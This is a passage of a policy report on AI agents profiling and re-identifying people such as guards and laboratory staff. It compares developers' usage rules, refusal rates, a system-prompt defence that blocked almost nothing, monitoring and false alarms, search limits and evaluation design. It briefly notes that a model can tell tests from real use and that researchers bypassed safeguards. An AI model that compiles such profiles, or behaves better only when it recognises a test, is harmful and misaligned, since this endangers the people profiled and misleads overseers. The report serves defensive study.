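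| Company | What it prohibits | Exceptions that could cover investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Identify, unmask, or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity" in order to harass, surveil or harm them | Journalism, authorised security research, and analysis that the person has agreed to |
| OpenAI | Attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" private or sensitive information without authorisation | Case-by-case approval for specific partners |
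| Google | Content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" | Possible for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where public benefit outweighs the harm |
| SpaceXSI | "Stalking, doxing, or phishing", espionage, and violations of privacy | None stated |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI mention combining information about a person. Anthropic's ban on compiling dossiers depends on the user's purpose, which a spy will not state. OpenAI's ban depends on whether the information is private or sensitive, and the policy doesn't specify when a set of public facts becomes private or sensitive. Anthropic also bars users from tracking people without consent through their movements, online activities or associations, even with data collected earlier, which would cover a sailor's old running logs.

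These clauses protect individuals, and an observer who wants only a ship's sailing date might not be profiling anyone. But OpenAI also prohibits intelligence work it has not approved, and SpaceXSI prohibits espionage.

No foreign intelligence service will obey a developer's usage rules, but the rules give the developer grounds for closing an account. Google looks for violations with automated systems and human reviewers, according to a help page on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. That figure covers every kind of violation, so the number banned for profiling is unknown.

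### How often models refused to profile someone

Chen and colleagues asked AI products to profile 30 consenting computer scientists, using three models with different web search setups. Of the 15 combinations tested, 14 refused none of the requests. The exception was a deep research product (an agent sold for long web investigations) running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused all 30.

| Setup | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Qwen3 |
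|---|---|---|---|
| No web search | 70% | 10% | 97% |
| Web search and reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The company's deep research product | 100% | Not tested | 0% |
| The profiling agent that Chen and colleagues built | 3% | 30% | 17% |

The models refused most often when they could do the least harm. Without web search, Qwen3, a Chinese model, refused 29 of the 30 requests, and every fact it gave about the remaining person was wrong. With search, it could find real information, and it refused none of the requests.

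A product that never refuses is not necessarily dangerous. With search and reasoning, Gemini complied every time, but fewer than 4% of the facts it gave were correct, compared with 92% for GPT-4o. The wrong facts could still harm someone with a similar name.

Gemini's four refusal rates ranged from 0% to 100%, even though they came from the same underlying model. The rates may differ partly because the deep research product received the whole assignment at once, while the researchers' agent gave the model one small step at a time. Gemini with ordinary search also received the whole request, so this can't be the full explanation. Google had probably added a rule to the deep research product. If so, a developer can block direct requests for a profile, but the same rule does not protect anyone from an outsider's agent built on the same model.

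Refusal rates also changed between versions. Inside the researchers' agent, GPT-4o refused nine of 30 requests, while the newer GPT-4.1 refused one. GPT-4.1 refused none in the second test with 30 volunteers.

Chen and colleagues then tried a defence that developers could introduce immediately. They added a system prompt, an instruction the model receives before any request, that told it to refuse privacy-related tasks. They tested it on four models at four stages of the agent's work: judging search results, extracting facts, updating the profile and reasoning across the facts.

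The instruction blocked nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations. In the other, GPT-4o failed to complete 6.9% of 510 reasoning steps, or about 35. That figure may overstate the effect, because the researchers counted badly formatted answers as successful defences. A model has the best chance of recognising profiling when it reasons across facts, because that is the stage where the agent combines its sources. People who build their own agents usually write the system prompt themselves, so they can leave the instruction out.

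All these models date from 2024 and 2025. More recent products have also responded inconsistently, even to direct requests for a home address. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) describes a December 2025 test by the technology site Futurism. Its writers asked Grok about 33 people who were not public figures and received correct, current home addresses for at least ten. Some of the addresses came from a data broker. The test predates SpaceXSI's current policy, so it does not show how Grok behaves now.

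Sherman, who led the Duke University study of data brokers, asked four other chatbots for "someone's home address", and all four refused. His test was easier to pass than Futurism's because he named nobody. When he asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he could look, both described the kinds of places that hold addresses. Gemini named particular people-search websites straight away, and ChatGPT did so after one more question. Sherman acknowledges that he could have found the same information with a search engine.

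It can also be hard to tell why an agent doesn't name someone. When Lermen and colleagues used an agent to try to identify 33 scientists from interviews with them, it gave no name for 22. The researchers report these cases as "refusals or abstentions", so some may reflect safeguards and others a lack of evidence.

Lermen and colleagues note that researchers have bypassed safeguards in tests of whether models will identify people. Dille (2026) reports in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that federal investigators have done the same in tests of whether models will plan attacks.

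### What a recent system card tested

Developers usually publish a system card with a major model, describing the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions an updated set of tests on tracking and surveillance. These run over several turns of a conversation, which makes them better suited to profiling than single-request tests. The summary gives no separate score for them, but reports that Sonnet 5's overall performance on harmful requests was comparable to Sonnet 4.6's and that it raised concerns earlier, for instance by asking about a user's purpose before starting work.

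The card's table of contents lists no section on re-identifying people or compiling profiles. Its surveillance tests are in a chapter on how the model responds to harmful requests, so they measure willingness more than ability. The card also reports how well Sonnet 5 performs in biology and in hacking, such as finding software flaws, but not how well it could find a bodyguard's home. Anthropic does have relevant tests, since its September report on misuse mentioned simulated tasks in which models locate people from fragments of information.

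### Training models to refuse

Refusals that a developer trains into a model also apply when an outside programmer writes the system prompt, but it is difficult to decide what the model should refuse. When Anthropic tested its coding tool on hacking-related requests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious ones much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. This trade-off is probably worse for profiling because so many people have an honest reason to look someone up.

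A model that refused every request to research a named person would be of little use to a journalist tracing a minister's business partners, a historian writing a biography, or people auditing their own digital traces. The 30 refusals by Gemini's deep research product all concerned people who had agreed to the search, but the product could not check this. A company could let users prove who they are before an audit, but it would then have to collect identity documents from people who are worried about their privacy.

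Narrower refusals would block fewer legitimate requests. A developer could train a model to withhold a private person's home address, daily route or children's school, no matter who asks, and still let it discuss the person's public work. That would protect bodyguards and their families without stopping most reporting. An observer could still infer a ship's sailing date, because doing so requires none of those details.

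Asking about the user's purpose is a gentler alternative. A spy can lie, but if the lie conflicts with the account's other activity, it may help a reviewer later.

### Monitoring a whole session or account

A monitor that reads a whole session can look for combinations of requests that a single-request filter misses, such as questions about the homes and routines of forty people who share an employer. Monitoring the whole account would also catch someone who spread those questions over a month.

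OpenAI already checks all the work that GPT-6 Astra does with tools for customers, looking for signs that the model itself is misbehaving. This takes significant compute. The same approach could work for misuse by customers, though nobody has published a test of how well it detects profiling.

Chen and colleagues' agent processed about 565,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each profile it made with Gemini, and each profile cost less than $3. Having the same model review all of those tokens once would cost about 35 cents at the input price they quote. A company could save money by having a cheaper model read everything and a better one read only the suspicious sessions.

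False alarms are a bigger problem than computing costs. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 10 million accounts are being used to build harmful profiles. A monitor that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other accounts would produce 800 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Only about 7% of the flagged accounts would belong to wrongdoers. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each flagged account, they would need about 1,800 hours. Automatic bans would save that time but cut off about 10,000 innocent customers.

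Many of those customers would be journalists and recruiters, whose work most resembles profiling. Reporters also have reason to fear the monitoring itself, because a company that keeps and analyses months of a reporter's questions is compiling a profile of her investigation, possibly including her sources. Privacy researchers who test hundreds of subjects would also trigger alarms, as would an employer auditing 5,000 staff with their permission, whose activity would look much like a foreign intelligence service's. Someone auditing only himself would probably go unnoticed.

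A monitor can look at who is asking as well as what they ask. Google reports that some hacking groups' operational security failures allowed it to disrupt their campaigns. This approach spares honest users, but more careful groups could escape it.

### Limits on people-search tools

An agent can report little about an obscure person without a search tool. In Chen and colleagues' tests, adding web search raised the share of GPT-4o's facts that were correct from zero to 71%. Most of the failures by Wen and Li's agents happened because the right name never appeared in their search results. Restricting what a search tool returns may therefore reduce harm more than instructing the model to be discreet.

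A developer could exclude data brokers' websites from its search results, or limit how many private people one account can research in a day. With a limit of 20 a day, one account would need 250 days to cover a base of 5,000 people. Fifty accounts would need only five days, so the limit works only if the developer can detect linked accounts. Anthropic prohibits opening several accounts to avoid detection, but it still has to find those accounts. These limits also do not affect agents that use someone else's search engine.

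Excluding data brokers would most hurt people auditing themselves, who need to know which brokers list them before they can ask for removal. A daily limit would hardly affect them, but it would slow a newspaper that wanted to check 519 people at military sites, as The i Paper did, and any researcher who needs a large sample. A company could raise the limit for such users, but it would first have to decide which of them to trust.

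### Vetted access for investigators

Some companies already relax their safeguards for approved users. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences, and OpenAI approves exceptions for specific partners. A similar programme could give journalists, academics and security auditors access to search functions that other users lack.

Deciding who counts as a journalist would be difficult. Bourdon and Schirer, who traced the guards of three presidents, are freelancers and might have failed a check that required a letter from a newspaper. A looser check might admit impostors, since Iranian and North Korean groups have posed as journalists. Applicants would also have to tell the developer what they were investigating, which is awkward if they are investigating the developer or its government.

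Governments may find it easier than reporters to get permission. Anthropic can tailor its restrictions for certain government customers, and OpenAI has a process for approving intelligence and police work. Neither policy describes a comparable route for the press, although reporters may not need one from Anthropic because its policy has a general exemption for journalism. A security agency could therefore have broader access than the people who scrutinise it. If developers published their criteria and the number of applicants they accept from each group, outsiders could at least see any such imbalance.

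Company rules also restrict academic researchers. OpenAI's policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and SpaceXSI requires anyone who circumvents its safeguards to have its official written consent. Both companies have good reasons to stop attackers from posing as testers, but the rules also let them decide who may check their claims.

### Sharing threat information

Some attackers divide their work among several companies' models, so a pattern may be visible only when the companies share information. The companies could exchange details of accounts and payment methods linked to a known group without revealing other users' conversations. Google already shares general advice on good practice and publishes reports on the groups it catches.

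Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly labels a reporter's account as hostile, she could lose access to every major model and not know where to complain. OpenAI lets users appeal against its decisions, but a shared list would need an appeals process whose decisions all its members accepted. Academic researchers would face the same risk when they run large tests. People auditing themselves would face it less often, but would have more trouble correcting a mistake because they have no employer to vouch for them.

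Developers could also warn the people whom an attacker has researched. A developer that found a list of a laboratory's staff in a banned account could alert the laboratory, which could tell its employees to distrust unexpected job offers. This would do little harm to honest investigators if the developer warned people only after confirming an attack. Warning the subjects of every suspicious search would alert officials to legitimate reporting about them.

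### Open-weight models

Most of these measures do not apply to open-weight models, which users can run themselves and connect to any search tool. A downloaded model still has its training to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the model can alter it.

Open-weight models used to be noticeably worse at this work. In Chen and colleagues' agent, Qwen3 found far fewer facts per person than Gemini did. It found 19, and 78% of those were correct. Kimi K3's results in Wen and Li's test suggest that this gap no longer offers much protection.

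Safeguards on commercial models can still stop people who lack the skill or patience to run their own model, such as many stalkers and petty criminals. They should do much less to stop an intelligence service. Limiting what search engines, data brokers and fitness apps supply is more useful against such a service, because any model needs that data.

### What a sound evaluation would contain

To test how well its model profiles security personnel, a developer would first need subjects the test could not harm. Consenting soldiers and laboratory staff would be more relevant than the forum users Lermen and colleagues studied. Their relatives and colleagues would also have to consent, since an agent investigating a soldier could expose her brother too. Using invented subjects would avoid the need for consent, but their traces may be tidier than real ones.

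The test subjects should have several kinds of trace, such as logged runs, photographs, professional profiles and data broker records. Researchers should give the agent each kind alone and then all of them together, so that they can tell whether it combined its sources or found everything in one careless post. They should score the agent on facts that a security officer listed beforehand, such as a sailing date.

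Testing agents on a fixed collection of pages would make the results easier to interpret than testing them on the live web. Lermen and colleagues point out that commercial search engines are opaque, which makes it hard to separate the agent's contribution from the search engine's. A sealed collection also keeps invented people off the public internet, where someone might mistake them for real ones.

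Developers should count false matches separately, which requires testing many people who have no match to find. Lermen and colleagues argue that a careful attacker should make no more wrong guesses about ordinary users than about their test subjects. Most of their tests left out people without a match, so this is uncertain for that group. If an agent makes no false matches among 300 such people, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,500, roughly what a search for rare targets would need, takes about 4,500 people. The only practical way for developers to reach that number is to use invented subjects.

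The human baseline should be trained analysts with the same material and several hours for each subject. Anthropic used a similar baseline in another field when it compared Sonnet 5 with 57 skilled people on an RNA design task. A third group of analysts working with the agent would show how much it helps people who are already competent, which is the most likely situation in an intelligence service.

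Developers need to test a model's abilities and its refusals separately. For some of its biology tests, Anthropic measures ability using a version of the model without safeguards. Developers could do the same for profiling, then give the released product both harmful requests and legitimate ones from reporters and people checking their own traces, and count how many of each it refuses. The results may still overstate how well the product behaves in real use if it behaves better when it recognises a test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 can largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

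A study's cost estimate should include failed attempts and the time people spend checking results. Suppose an agent costs $3 per profile, an analyst paid $50 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each one, and one profile in 20 reveals something useful. Each useful result then costs $310, including $60 for the agent. Reporting only the $3 would understate the cost of a useful result by a factor of about a hundred.

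Publishing such an evaluation in full would help attackers as well as defenders. Lermen and colleagues withheld their agent, exact prompts and tool settings. This was sensible, but it prevents others from repeating the experiment exactly. Researchers could publish the scores and the design, and let other developers and government testers rerun the test under a confidentiality agreement.
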